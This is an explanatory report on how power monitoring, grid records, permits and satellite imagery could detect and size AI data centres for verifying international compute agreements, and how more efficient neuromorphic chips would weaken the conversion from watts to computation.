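# Power monitoring as a measure of AI compute, and what energy-efficient neuromorphic hardware would do to it

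## What power monitoring is meant to reveal, and what neuromorphic hardware is

In AI governance, power monitoring means measuring electricity use to find large computing facilities, estimate how much computing they can do, or check what they are running. Advanced AI needs thousands of specialised chips. These draw a lot of electricity and turn it into heat, which is hard to do without leaving traces in grid records, cables and cooling plant. Several groups of researchers have therefore listed power data among the tools governments could use to verify an agreement to limit AI. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom had all relied on computing figures that developers report themselves, which leaves a gap for such tools to fill.

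Neuromorphic hardware is a loose family of chips modelled on features of the brain. Its developers claim that it can do some AI work with a tenth to a thousandth of the energy that current chips use. If they are right, anyone who measures the power these chips use and assumes they are ordinary chips will underestimate how much computing they do, perhaps by a lot.

### Power, energy and computation

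Power is the rate at which energy is used. Averaged over the year, a typical American home uses about 26 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of energy a day, which is a little over one kilowatt (kW) of power. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, took about 3,600 kWh a day by the figure Ansari cites, which is an average of 150 kW, or about as much as 140 homes use.

Computation also has a rate and an amount. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of them per second. The Nvidia H100, the data-centre chip this literature uses as its reference, can perform about 10^15 FLOP/s. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, put the largest training runs of that year at about 10^25 FLOP. One H100 working at 40 per cent of its peak rate would take almost 800 years to perform that many operations,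 and 10,000 of them would take about a month.

Training sets a model's internal numbers, its parameters, from data. Inference is the use of the finished model. A single act of inference takes very little computation by comparison. A model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 10^14 FLOP to write an answer of a few hundred words, which is a tenth of a second of an H100's peak output. But with millions of users, inference can keep as many chips busy as training does, so a large electricity bill alone is not enough to tell which of the two is going on.

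The distinction matters because most rules are about training. A compute threshold is an amount or rate of computation above which a rule applies. The EU AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP of training. US Executive Order 14110, which the government revoked in January 2025, also set a rate threshold, covering computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 FLOP/s, or roughly 100,000 H100s. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four name thresholds, with outright bans starting anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

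*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the lowest of those bans. It would also require approval for training above 10^22 FLOP and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. (An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, whatever chips supply it.) Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40 per cent of peak, they would take eighteen days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24.

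IT power is the power that servers and networking use. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is a facility's total power divided by its IT power. A facility that draws 12 megawatts (MW) with a PUE of 1.2 uses 10 MW for IT and 2 MW for cooling and other building loads. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, but the server around it needs power too, so estimates per chip depend on what they include. Koopmanschap and Barten put 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 MW, or 1 kW each. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put 5,000 H100s at about 6 MW, or 1.2 kW each. An energy figure's measurement boundary is what the figure includes, and it will matter much more for neuromorphic chips than for these two estimates.

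### Locating, sizing and checking

In these proposals, "power monitoring" can mean locating an undeclared facility, estimating the capacity of a known one, or checking what a declared one runs. These three tasks need different data and different degrees of cooperation, and researchers who are hopeful about one are often doubtful about another.

Of the uses of power monitoring, locating data centres needs the least cooperation. A data centre runs day and night, so its load stays high and flat, while the load of most commercial buildings rises and falls with working hours. An analyst with grid data can therefore look for high, flat loads that match no declared site. In an early statement of the idea, Wasil and colleagues list energy monitoring among ten verification methods and class it with those that a state can use without the other side's permission, since the state could obtain grid data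 by espionage or use devices that measure grid activity. As a precedent, they cite economic researchers who compared China's energy consumption with its reported growth and suspected that the growth was exaggerated. They also note that a state could try to evade monitoring by masking the consumption or putting the data centre inside a power plant.

Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include power monitoring as a way to find hidden facilities, but few of the five rely on it heavily. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues list it alongside supply-chain tracking, mandatory reporting, intelligence work, inspections and whistleblowers. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), are more positive and expect even coarse data on a country's electrical infrastructure to help expose omissions in its declarations. Their concern is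 political, because the layout of a power grid is itself a strategic secret and a state that opens it to inspection reveals more than where its data centres are.

Scher and Thiergart think inspectors should track chips rather than data centres. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about as much power as 5,500 American homes, which they judge too little to stand out, and developers are learning to spread one training run over many such sites. Scher is an author of all three of these works, so the field is less divided than their differences suggest. Power data can still catch a big, careless violator, but it may miss a state that has planned around power monitoring.

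To size a facility whose location is known, Wasil and colleagues propose measuring the energy that reaches it, converting that into an approximate number of FLOP, and comparing the result with what the agreement permits. They describe the relationship between energy consumption and computation as direct, but add that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations and that the conversion needs more research. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), however, write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that there is no simple way to deduce a chip's rate of computation from outside, because chips may do anything from under 1 per cent to around 90 per cent of the work they are capable of. The two positions are compatible if one distinguishes capacity from use. A site's electrical supply limits how many chips of a known type it can run, but its consumption on a given day is a much weaker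 guide to how many operations those chips performed.

Checking takes place inside a declared facility, with meters that both sides have agreed to. Baker and colleagues give power data its most developed role here. They describe six layers of verification, each meant to verify compliance by itself. One layer combines sensors, such as power meters, with chips that the inspectors trust. The sensors estimate all the computing that took place, and the trusted chips re-run samples of the declared work to confirm that it was real. If the declared work accounts for nearly all of the total, little computing is left over for a secret training run. A precise estimate might require a sensor on every AI chip, which means millions of devices, and Baker and colleagues still expect significant error. They do not use power to look for hidden sites.

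Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) later defined the limits of this scheme more precisely in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* They define a hidden-compute bound, β, as the most undeclared computation that a power reading cannot rule out, as a fraction of the machine's declared capacity. From measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, they conclude that power readings alone constrain hidden computing only weakly, and that inspectors do much better if they can re-run the declared work.

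Power monitoring can also be used to check what kind of work is running. A power trace, the record of power over time, may look different for training and for inference. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) frames detection as a statistical test of whether a monitored facility is running undeclared training. Most of the policy literature is wary of relying on such tests. Scher and Thiergart expect that a determined state could fake the pattern unless inspectors first get temporary access to the code and record what permitted work looks like on that site's own machines. Harack and colleagues hold that even detailed power data cannot yet identify workloads reliably, whether or not anyone is trying to deceive. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists tamper-detecting power meters among the devices that operators could add to existing machines, while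 noting that they cannot verify the content of a computation. Ansari rates power monitoring as deployable today for coarse detection, but in April 2026 could find no published study of its false alarm rate.

Scher and Thiergart rate one check, the crudest, as highly feasible within a year. If an operator unplugs a data centre, inspectors can confirm from its power draw that the chips are off, provided they also know about any on-site power generation.

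### The assumption about energy per operation

None of these proposals would rest a treaty on power data alone. But every use of power data as a guide to computing requires knowing, at least roughly, the energy per operation, which is the number of joules a machine uses for one arithmetic step. For an H100 at its peak rate, the figure is about 0.7 picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule, counting only the chip. An analyst searching grid records needs that figure to decide how large a load to look for. An inspector sizing a site needs it to convert power into computing capacity, and one checking a declared workload needs it to calculate how much power the work should have taken.

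The assumption has been reasonable so far because most AI computing runs on a few families of similar chips. They do the same kind of dense arithmetic, use the same kind of memory, and come from the same factories. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside them. A monitor who knows roughly which chips a country can buy can therefore estimate how much power they use.

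Energy per operation falls over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement in performance per watt of about 1.6 times a year, which compounds to a factor of ten in five years, a hundred in ten and a thousand in fifteen. Monitors can account for this by updating their figures, since the new chips are commercial products with published specifications. A neuromorphic system that used a tenth of the energy per operation would bring five years of that progress at once, and perhaps only to the party that built it.

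### What neuromorphic hardware is

A conventional AI chip keeps most of a model's parameters in separate memory and moves them to its arithmetic units whenever it needs them. It also processes nearly every number in the model, even those that don't affect the result. By contrast, the brain's connections both store and process information, and most nerve cells are inactive most of the time. Neuromorphic hardware copies one or both of these features, by putting memory beside the processing or by activating circuits only when a signal arrives. Carver Mead, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology, brought the word "neuromorphic" into use around 1990, and engineers have since broadened its meaning considerably.

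A spiking neural network fits the second feature. In an ordinary network, each unit passes a number to its neighbours at every step. A spiking unit adds up its inputs, loses a little of the total over time, and sends out a brief, identical pulse, called a spike, only when the total crosses a threshold. For example, a unit might have a threshold of 1, lose a tenth of its total at each step, and then receive an input of 0.4. Its total goes from 0.4 to 0.76 to 1.08, so it spikes at the third step and resets. It sends nothing during the first two steps, so the units after it have nothing from it to process.

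Chips built to run such networks are neuromorphic in the narrow sense. Intel's Loihi 2, a research chip from 2021, holds up to a million spiking units, all in digital circuits. IBM's NorthPole, from 2023, is neuromorphic only in how it arranges memory. It has 256 processing cores with memory beside each, and it runs ordinary networks without spikes. Analogue in-memory chips go further and compute inside the memory itself. IBM's HERMES research chip stores each parameter as the electrical conductance of a tiny piece of material. When a voltage is applied, the current that flows equals the voltage times the conductance, and the currents add up where wires join. The circuit thus carries out a neural network's multiplications and additions physically, with some loss of precision.

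A claim about "neuromorphic" savings may refer to any of these designs, which affect monitoring differently. IBM built NorthPole and HERMES for inference, whereas most compute thresholds count training. Loihi 2 computes with spikes, which are not floating-point operations, so a threshold written in FLOP does not specify how to count its computation.

The efficiency factor, k, avoids the counting problem by comparing whole tasks. It is the energy a stated comparison system uses for a task, divided by the energy a new system uses for the same task at the same quality. It also depends on the measurement boundary. A chip may use a hundredth of the energy of the chip it is compared with while the rest of the server uses as much as before, and a meter on the facility's supply measures the total.

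If k applied to a whole facility, work that now takes 10 MW would take 1 MW at a k of 10, 100 kW at a k of 100, and 10 kW, the load of about nine American homes, at a k of 1,000. At which of those values would locating, sizing, and checking each fail? Has anyone measured a k that large on the kind of work the thresholds are about?

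## Estimating AI compute from a facility's power

Estimating computation from a power reading takes two divisions and three multiplications. Each requires a number that the electricity meter doesn't supply, and most of the uncertainty in the estimate comes from those numbers.

### From megawatts to FLOP

An analyst who knows a facility's power works through four formulas:

1. IT power = facility power ÷ PUE
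2. Number of chips = IT power ÷ IT power per chip
3. Peak rate = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip
4. Total computation = peak rate × utilisation × time

PUE is the easiest input to guess because it varies little. Epoch AI, a research group, keeps a public database of large AI data centres, and its *Methodology* gives a default PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. These defaults are for full capacity, and averages over a year can be lower. Google's data centres averaged 1.09 in 2025.

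The power per chip is harder to estimate, because a chip's data sheet gives only its thermal design power, roughly the most it should draw in sustained use. That leaves out the rest of the server and the equipment that connects servers to each other. From the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 AI chips, Epoch AI calculates that a server draws 1.53 times as much power as its AI chips, and that all the IT equipment together draws 1.14 times as much as the servers. With a PUE of 1.4, the whole facility draws 2.44 times as much as its AI chips. The chips therefore account for only about 40 per cent of the facility's power, and dividing the whole supply by the data-sheet figure would give more than twice the actual number of chips.

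Peak FLOP/s also comes from data sheets. Nvidia usually advertises the rate "with sparsity", a technique for skipping zeros, which doubles the figure even though most training runs don't use it. Product names can also cause a twofold error, because a GB200 "superchip" contains two of the chips that most people count. Chips calculate faster when they store each number in fewer bits, so an H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 2×10^15 with 8-bit ones. Epoch AI uses the 8-bit rate because it thinks most frontier training now runs in that format, so its H100-equivalent is 1.979×10^15 FLOP/s.

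Utilisation is the fraction of the peak rate that goes into useful work. Chips fall short of their peak mostly because they wait for data from memory or other chips. Breakdowns reduce utilisation much less. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that, after accounting for failures and recovery, Google trained Gemini 1.0 at 97 per cent of its normal speed and Gemini 2.5 at 93 per cent.

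Power is a poor guide to utilisation. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) trained the same image classifier twice on a server with eight H100s, changing only the batch size, which is the number of images processed at a time. With small batches, training took almost 27 hours at a median of 4.7 kW. With large batches, it took a little over five hours at 6.3 kW, so the server worked about five times as fast for a third more power.

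The last input is time, which matters because most thresholds apply to total compute. An analyst who has only an annual electricity figure must make an assumption about how hard the servers worked during the year. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, assume that AI servers average 80 per cent of their maximum computing level when training models, and 20 per cent by 2030 when serving users. The previous edition, from 2024, assumed 40 per cent for serving users. Industry experts told the team that this was much too high, but there is hardly any measured data to confirm either number.

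### A base case: 10^26 FLOP in 90 days

Suppose a developer wants to perform 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU threshold, in 90 days, using H100s that each do 4×10^14 useful FLOP/s, or 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the run needs 1.3×10^19 FLOP/s, or about 32,000 chips. At 1.3 kW per chip, including all overheads, the chips draw 42 MW, as much as tens of thousands of American homes. Over the 90 days they use 90 gigawatt-hours (GWh).

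Measurements support the assumption of 1.3 kW per chip. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) analyses data showing that H100 servers averaged 0.96 kW per chip while training a model the size of GPT-3. Multiplying by 1.14 for other IT equipment and by a PUE of 1.2 gives 1.31 kW.

An inspector would do the calculation in reverse, starting from the power reading. Dividing a reading of 42 MW by 1.2 gives 35 MW of IT power. At 1.09 kW of IT power per chip, that is enough for 32,000 chips, with a combined peak of 3.2×10^19 FLOP/s. At 40 per cent utilisation, the chips would perform 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

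The table below changes one assumption at a time and keeps the power per chip at 1.3 kW.

| Assumption | Chips | Facility power | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 32,000 | 42 MW | 90 GWh |
| 30 per cent utilisation | 43,000 | 56 MW | 120 GWh |
| 50 per cent utilisation | 26,000 | 33 MW | 72 GWh |
| 30 days | 96,000 | 125 MW | 90 GWh |
| 180 days | 16,000 | 21 MW | 90 GWh |
| One year | 7,900 | 10 MW | 90 GWh |
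| 8-bit numbers, 40 per cent utilisation | 16,000 | 21 MW | 45 GWh |

A longer training run needs less power but the same total energy. A developer who can wait a year needs only 10 MW, so capping a site's power limits the size of a training run only if someone also monitors how long the run lasts. Utilisation and number format affect both power and energy. The 8-bit row is optimistic because some training steps usually stay in 16 bits or spend their time moving data.

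The assumptions also compound, so the power needed for two runs of the same size on the same model of chip can differ by a factor of about twenty. The same 10^26 FLOP takes about 8 MW with 8-bit numbers, 50 per cent utilisation and 180 days, but 167 MW with 16-bit numbers, 30 per cent utilisation and 30 days.

### Rated power and measured power

Analysts often know a facility's power capacity, from a permit or a grid connection, but not its consumption. Estimating chip count from capacity requires a different power-per-chip figure than estimating it from consumption, because builders size the electrical supply for a worst-case load that servers rarely reach.

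At Brookhaven National Laboratory, Latif and colleagues tested a server rated at 10.2 kW. Even in a stress test that pushed its AI chips and ordinary processors to the limit together, it peaked at about 8.4 kW, 18 per cent below its rating. It drew a median of 7.9 kW while training a language model and 1.9 kW when idle.

One server might be unusual, so Newkirk and colleagues combined these measurements with public benchmark results from clusters of up to 64 servers. Across nine training workloads, no server averaged more than 76 per cent of its rated power. Estimates based on the rating were wrong by 27 to 37 per cent, whereas a statistical model that accounted for the amount of arithmetic in each workload was wrong by about 11 per cent. Relying on the rating is dangerous for a monitor because it undercounts servers. If a thousand such servers average 7.67 kW each, dividing their total power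 by the 10.2 kW rating gives a count of only about 750.

*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) used measurements of H100 servers at a US national laboratory to simulate a year of operation for whole facilities. With every server busy, a simulated facility running training and fine-tuning jobs drew 73 per cent of its design power, and one answering users' requests drew 80 per cent. The measured jobs were much smaller than a frontier training run, which may keep its chips busier.

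The gap between rated and actual power also varies with the workload, so analysts can't correct for it by subtracting a constant. In *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026) measured the power draw of two newer Nvidia chips, the B200 and B300. The chips drew 92 to 97 per cent of their rated power on an image model that, like language models, consists mostly of large matrix multiplications, but between 36 and 80 per cent on three other image models. These figures cover only the chip's own board, so they aren't directly comparable with the Brookhaven figures, which include the rest of the server. They do suggest that a well-run training job may come close to the chip's limit.

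Operators can also lower the limit themselves. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta data centre with 150 MW of IT power. Meta calculated that it could have held about 108,000 H100s. The formula, with the H100 server's rating and Epoch AI's 1.14, gives 103,000. But Meta installed about 83,000 GB200 chips, for which the formula gives only 72,000.

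The difference arises mainly because Meta planned for 960 watts per chip, though the rating is 1,200. Electricity was scarcer than chips, and Meta projected that cutting a chip's power from 1,200 to 1,000 watts would reduce its performance by only 5 per cent. It therefore made sense to run more chips at lower power. After testing the finished cluster, Meta raised the limit to 1,020 watts. Any operator short of electricity has the same incentive, so analysts who rely on ratings will tend to undercount chips at the sites where power is scarcest.

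Even power meters inside the building need checking. Ardestani and colleagues found that readings from the racks' power supplies were consistently too high. Meta checked them against an oscilloscope and sensors on the electrical panels, then corrected them.

### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Outside analysts seldom have a meter reading, so Epoch AI looks at how heat leaves the building. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains why the cooling equipment is so visible. A GB200 rack uses more than 100 kW, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre, which is too much for fans and air conditioning alone. Liquid carries the heat away from the chips, and large machines outside or on the roof release it. Some are air-cooled chillers, which blow outdoor air over refrigerator coils, and others are cooling towers, which evaporate water.

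Epoch AI identifies the type of machine in satellite images, counts the units, and measures features such as the number and diameter of the fans. It then estimates each unit's cooling capacity from a statistical fit to the specifications of hundreds of products. The rest is two formulas:

- IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
- Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

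The cooling overhead accounts for heat from sources other than the IT equipment, such as power supplies and lighting.

A second model connects IT power to chips. If Epoch AI knows which chips a site has and how many, it multiplies their number by the server power per chip and by 1.14 to get the IT power, and it trusts this estimate more than the cooling-based one. Usually it doesn't know, so it works backwards from the IT power. It looks up which chips the owner had bought by the time the building opened, allowing three months between sale and installation. For a Google building that opened in early 2026, it would assume a mix of two generations of Google's own AI chips, the TPU v6e and v7. For a Microsoft building from spring 2025, it would assume Nvidia B200s. It then divides the IT power by the power per chip, including overheads, to get the number of chips, and multiplies that by the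 chip's 8-bit FLOP/s.

At one building of Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and used its model to estimate their combined capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit document lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which is about 212 MW by the industry's standard conversion. This close agreement confirms only the step from fans to cooling capacity. Epoch AI estimates that each building at the site has 79 MW of IT power, far less than the towers could cool. Some of the difference may be spare capacity for hot days and breakdowns. An analyst who assumed that the computers used all the cooling capacity would overestimate their power by a factor of more than two.

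Stargate Abilene, a Texas data centre used by OpenAI, is a better test of the whole method because Epoch AI had six sources for its power. Some were direct reports, and others came from the cooling and chip models. The figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

In theory, the cooling model could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, because the same machine removes more or less heat depending on how the operator runs it. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. Epoch AI had adjusted the model using some of the same data, so estimates for new sites may be less accurate. Epoch AI expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 per cent of the time. For a site estimated at 100 MW, that range is roughly 70 to 140 MW.

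The worst errors come from misidentifying the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was too much for a building of that size. It later learned what the machines were, but a mistake that produced a believable number would have been harder to notice. The model doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings, which can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside.

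These checks all concern power. The estimate of computing capacity also depends on a guess about which chips the facility uses, and a wrong guess can throw the estimate off by more than a factor of 1.4. For example, Google's v7 chip (Ironwood) has 5.6 times the peak FLOP/s per watt of the v5p from two years earlier.

### How the conversion drifts with ordinary chips

The Omaha site shows how fast a figure for compute per watt can go out of date. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, estimates that the site has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of IT power. It projects 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, so compute per watt would rise 2.7-fold in about two years.

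The contrast between individual buildings is greater still, because Epoch AI assigns all five the same 79 MW.

| Building | Opening date | H100-equivalents added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 401,000 |

If the projections hold, the fifth building will have ten times the computing capacity of the first for the same electricity. A monitor who still used the 2024 conversion would underestimate its capacity by a factor of 10, the same error as for a building full of neuromorphic chips with an efficiency factor of 10. The projections are uncertain because Epoch AI infers the chips from Google's purchases, and in May 2026 the land for the last two buildings was still empty.

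The industry's long-run progress has been slower than that. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the best chips had doubled their 16-bit FLOP/s per watt every two years, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, a page with entries up to September 2026, still gives roughly 40 per cent a year. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) finds a similar rate for Nvidia's data-centre chips. The energy for 10^12 16-bit operations fell from 14.1 joules on the P100 (2016) to 1.28 on the A100 (2020) and 0.44 on the B200 (2024). The fitted trend is a fall of 31 per cent a year, or 45 per cent more computation per joule.

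When each chip uses its lowest-precision format, the energy per operation fell by 42 per cent a year, which is equivalent to a 72 per cent annual increase in computation per joule. Much of the recent gain therefore comes from using fewer bits per number. This is also true of Google's chips, where the 5.6-fold improvement from the v5p to Ironwood shrinks to about 2.8-fold if both use 16-bit numbers. The rest comes from Ironwood's support for faster 8-bit arithmetic. Such gains are limited because the number of bits can only be reduced so far.

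These trends all divide peak speed by rated power. Figures from chips in use are scarcer and tend to be lower. Jouppi and colleagues report that the carbon emissions from running Google's chips fell by a factor of 3.7 per operation performed from the v5p to Ironwood. If the electricity was equally clean for both chips, measured efficiency rose by the same factor, which is about two thirds of the gain in peak speed per rated watt. Ardestani and colleagues put the GB200's training performance per watt at about twice the H100's for their 150 MW site. The two chips came out about two years apart, so this fits the 40 per cent trend well.

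An analyst who counts chips instead of watts still needs to know their generation, because each generation draws more power. *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (2026) estimates the maximum power per chip, including its share of the server, at 1,454 watts for the B200 and 2,631 for Nvidia's newer Rubin. At those rates, a megawatt supplies almost 700 B200s but only 380 Rubins.

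If their efficiency improves by 40 per cent a year, ordinary chips take almost seven years to become ten times as efficient, compared with five years at the faster rate that Scher and Thiergart cite. Two years of improvement at 40 per cent would cut the base case's power from 42 MW to about 21 MW, if utilisation, duration and number format stayed the same.

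## Finding large AI facilities from outside

Analysts have to find a facility before they can estimate its compute from its power use. They look for signs of facilities in news reports, public records, grid data and satellite images. Epoch AI does this for its database using mostly public sources, so its results roughly indicate the least a government could achieve.

### News, company statements and permits

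Most searches start with published information. Epoch AI collects leads from company announcements, news reports, social media and other people's databases. It learned of a group of Amazon data centres in Mississippi from the *New York Times*, but knew only that they were in Madison County. It searched satellite images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land with new buildings nearby, which it recognised because they matched an Amazon data centre in Indiana. A search for one site can also reveal others, as when Epoch AI found Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in an Ohio business park.

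Companies can announce a facility before construction starts, but many don't want publicity at that stage. *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*, by Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, describes developers who work through obscure holding companies for as long as they can. Meta used one called Wildcat LLC.

Announcements can also be wrong. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), compares one developer's statements with pictures of its site. In October 2024 Khazna, a data-centre builder in the United Arab Emirates, announced a 100 MW facility in Ajman that would be running by the third quarter of 2025. On 21 April 2025 it said that the steel structures were complete. A satellite image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the frame still looked incomplete in August. FAS acknowledges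 that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but by August the company had postponed completion of the first phase to December 2026. An analyst who believed the first announcement would have counted the 100 MW more than a year too early.

Permits are more reliable. Developers in the United States need approval from local authorities before they build, and many of those authorities put the documents online. Air-quality permits are especially useful because they list the number and capacity of a data centre's backup diesel generators, which pollute the air when they run. Operators often buy enough generators to power the whole site at its peak, so a permit for 40 generators of 3 MW each would suggest a facility of about 120 MW. But Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes far below peak power, increasingly so at the largest AI sites, where this calculation would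 give too low a figure.

Gas turbines need air permits. The applications may include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name, and an analyst can get them before there is anything to photograph. This works only if the developer applies and the local authority publishes the application. Many places outside the United States publish much less, and a published plan may change after approval.

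### Grid requests and utility records

A large data centre also has to ask a utility for a grid interconnection. *Information Is Power*, Maksimov's paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, explains that operators use this process to report their peak demand, the most power they will need at the connection point. The request therefore shows where the facility will be and how much power it could draw, often well before construction. It contains little information about how power use will vary from hour to hour.

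Outsiders can rarely see these requests. Anyone can download lists of the power plants waiting to connect to the grid, but Cleanview found no public equivalent for data centres. An analyst therefore needs help from the utility or the grid operator, and under a treaty that would usually mean help from the state being inspected.

Many of the requests also come to nothing. *Midterms provide clarity on data center development* (Howland, 2026) quotes the head of Vistra, a large US power company, as saying that speculation by developers had inflated the queues across the country, especially in Texas. Utilities and states are trying to fix this, and *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) describes special tariffs meant to weed out projects that nobody seriously intends to build. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland,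 2026) reports a filing in which the US Department of Energy argued for continuously tracking whether each project enters service, shrinks, is delayed or is cancelled. The department wants to charge the right customers for new power plants, but the record would help a monitor more directly than the tariffs would, because it would show which requests had turned into real loads.

Once a facility is running, its electricity use is much better evidence than its request for power, because an analyst can look for the high, flat load of a data centre. Utilities have billing meters, but according to Maksimov, most large loads have no real-time monitoring, so grid engineers investigating a sudden drop in demand have to rely on recorders near the site. One very large drop occurred in Virginia when 60 data centres responded to a voltage disturbance by switching from the grid to their own generators.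 If engineers struggle to reconstruct events of that size, a monitor shouldn't expect utilities to have detailed power traces ready for every site.

### Satellite and thermal images

Satellite images need no cooperation from the country being searched, which makes them the obvious tool for a suspicious government. Data halls themselves are not very distinctive. They are big, pale, flat-roofed buildings, much like warehouses. Epoch AI therefore looks for three kinds of equipment that, in combination, warehouses and factories lack:

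- **Cooling equipment** appears as rectangular units with fans on top, on the roof or beside the building.
- **Backup generators** are plain, container-like boxes in a neat row along the building, sometimes with exhaust stacks.
- **Substations**, which connect the site to the grid, look like grey slabs covered with boxes and cables.

This works less well in some countries. In China, for instance, substations are often indoors, so an analyst may see only the cables coming out.

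FAS estimates that an analyst needs images with a resolution of 50 centimetres or better to identify these features, and better than 30 centimetres to see the small fans on an air-cooled chiller. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images, but at 10 metres per pixel they show little more than cleared land and new buildings. Sharper commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Even at the lowest price, one pass over the 48 contiguous US states would cost more than $100 million. Private researchers therefore buy images of places they have already learned about from other sources.

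Another limitation is that the site may look like any other large building under construction for much of the project, which typically takes 18 to 30 months from concept to operation. Builders clear the land, lay foundations, put up a steel frame and add a roof and walls before they install the cooling and substations. Until the roof goes on, however, the foundations may show where the rows of computers will stand.

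The FAS study is sometimes more optimistic than this suggests, but it covers only two sites, both already known. At the second, xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, the local utility had published the capacity of two substations, 8 MW and 150 MW. Later images showed a third, about the same size as the 150 MW one, so it probably had a similar capacity, and the utility confirmed this. The inference worked because FAS could compare the new substation with a nearby one of known capacity. FAS concludes that ordinary satellite images are good for following construction at a known site but poorly suited to finding unknown data centres, even very large ones.

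Ordinary images also can't show whether installed equipment is running, but thermal images can, because a working data centre gives off heat. SynMax, a company that monitors energy projects, used a drone to take thermal images of a 50 MW unit at Vineland that was reported to start in October 2025. Cooling equipment covered the roof, but all of it was cold, so the company concluded that the unit wasn't operating. A hostile state would refuse to let drones into its airspace, but satellites don't need that access. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* advertises thermal images from orbit as a way for investors to learn when a site starts operating. SatVu launched its second satellite, with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, in March 2026. SynMax and SatVu both sell the services they describe, and FAS still treats thermal imagery of data centres as a subject for future research.

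### How much the search has found

On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database contained 46 per cent of the AI computing capacity deployed worldwide, with a 90 per cent interval from 30 to 79 per cent. Thirteen months earlier the estimate had been 15 per cent, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The database now covers 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts (GW) of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 GW.

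The 46 per cent is a share of computing capacity, not of facilities. Epoch AI gets it by comparing its sites with its estimate of all the AI chips sold. The average site in the database is large, at about 157 MW of IT power. The other 54 per cent is missing because Epoch AI mostly works through the biggest sites first, concentrates on the United States, and leaves out most data centres that opened before 2024, not because anyone is concealing it. Epoch AI also says that many sites below 100 MW, which are less likely to make the news, could add up to a significant amount of computing. The rapid rise from 15 per cent suggests that effort has been the main constraint so far, but we can't infer from it how far the figure could rise if Epoch AI had to find every site.

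Chip sales provide a separate check. Koopmanschap and Barten report that, of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

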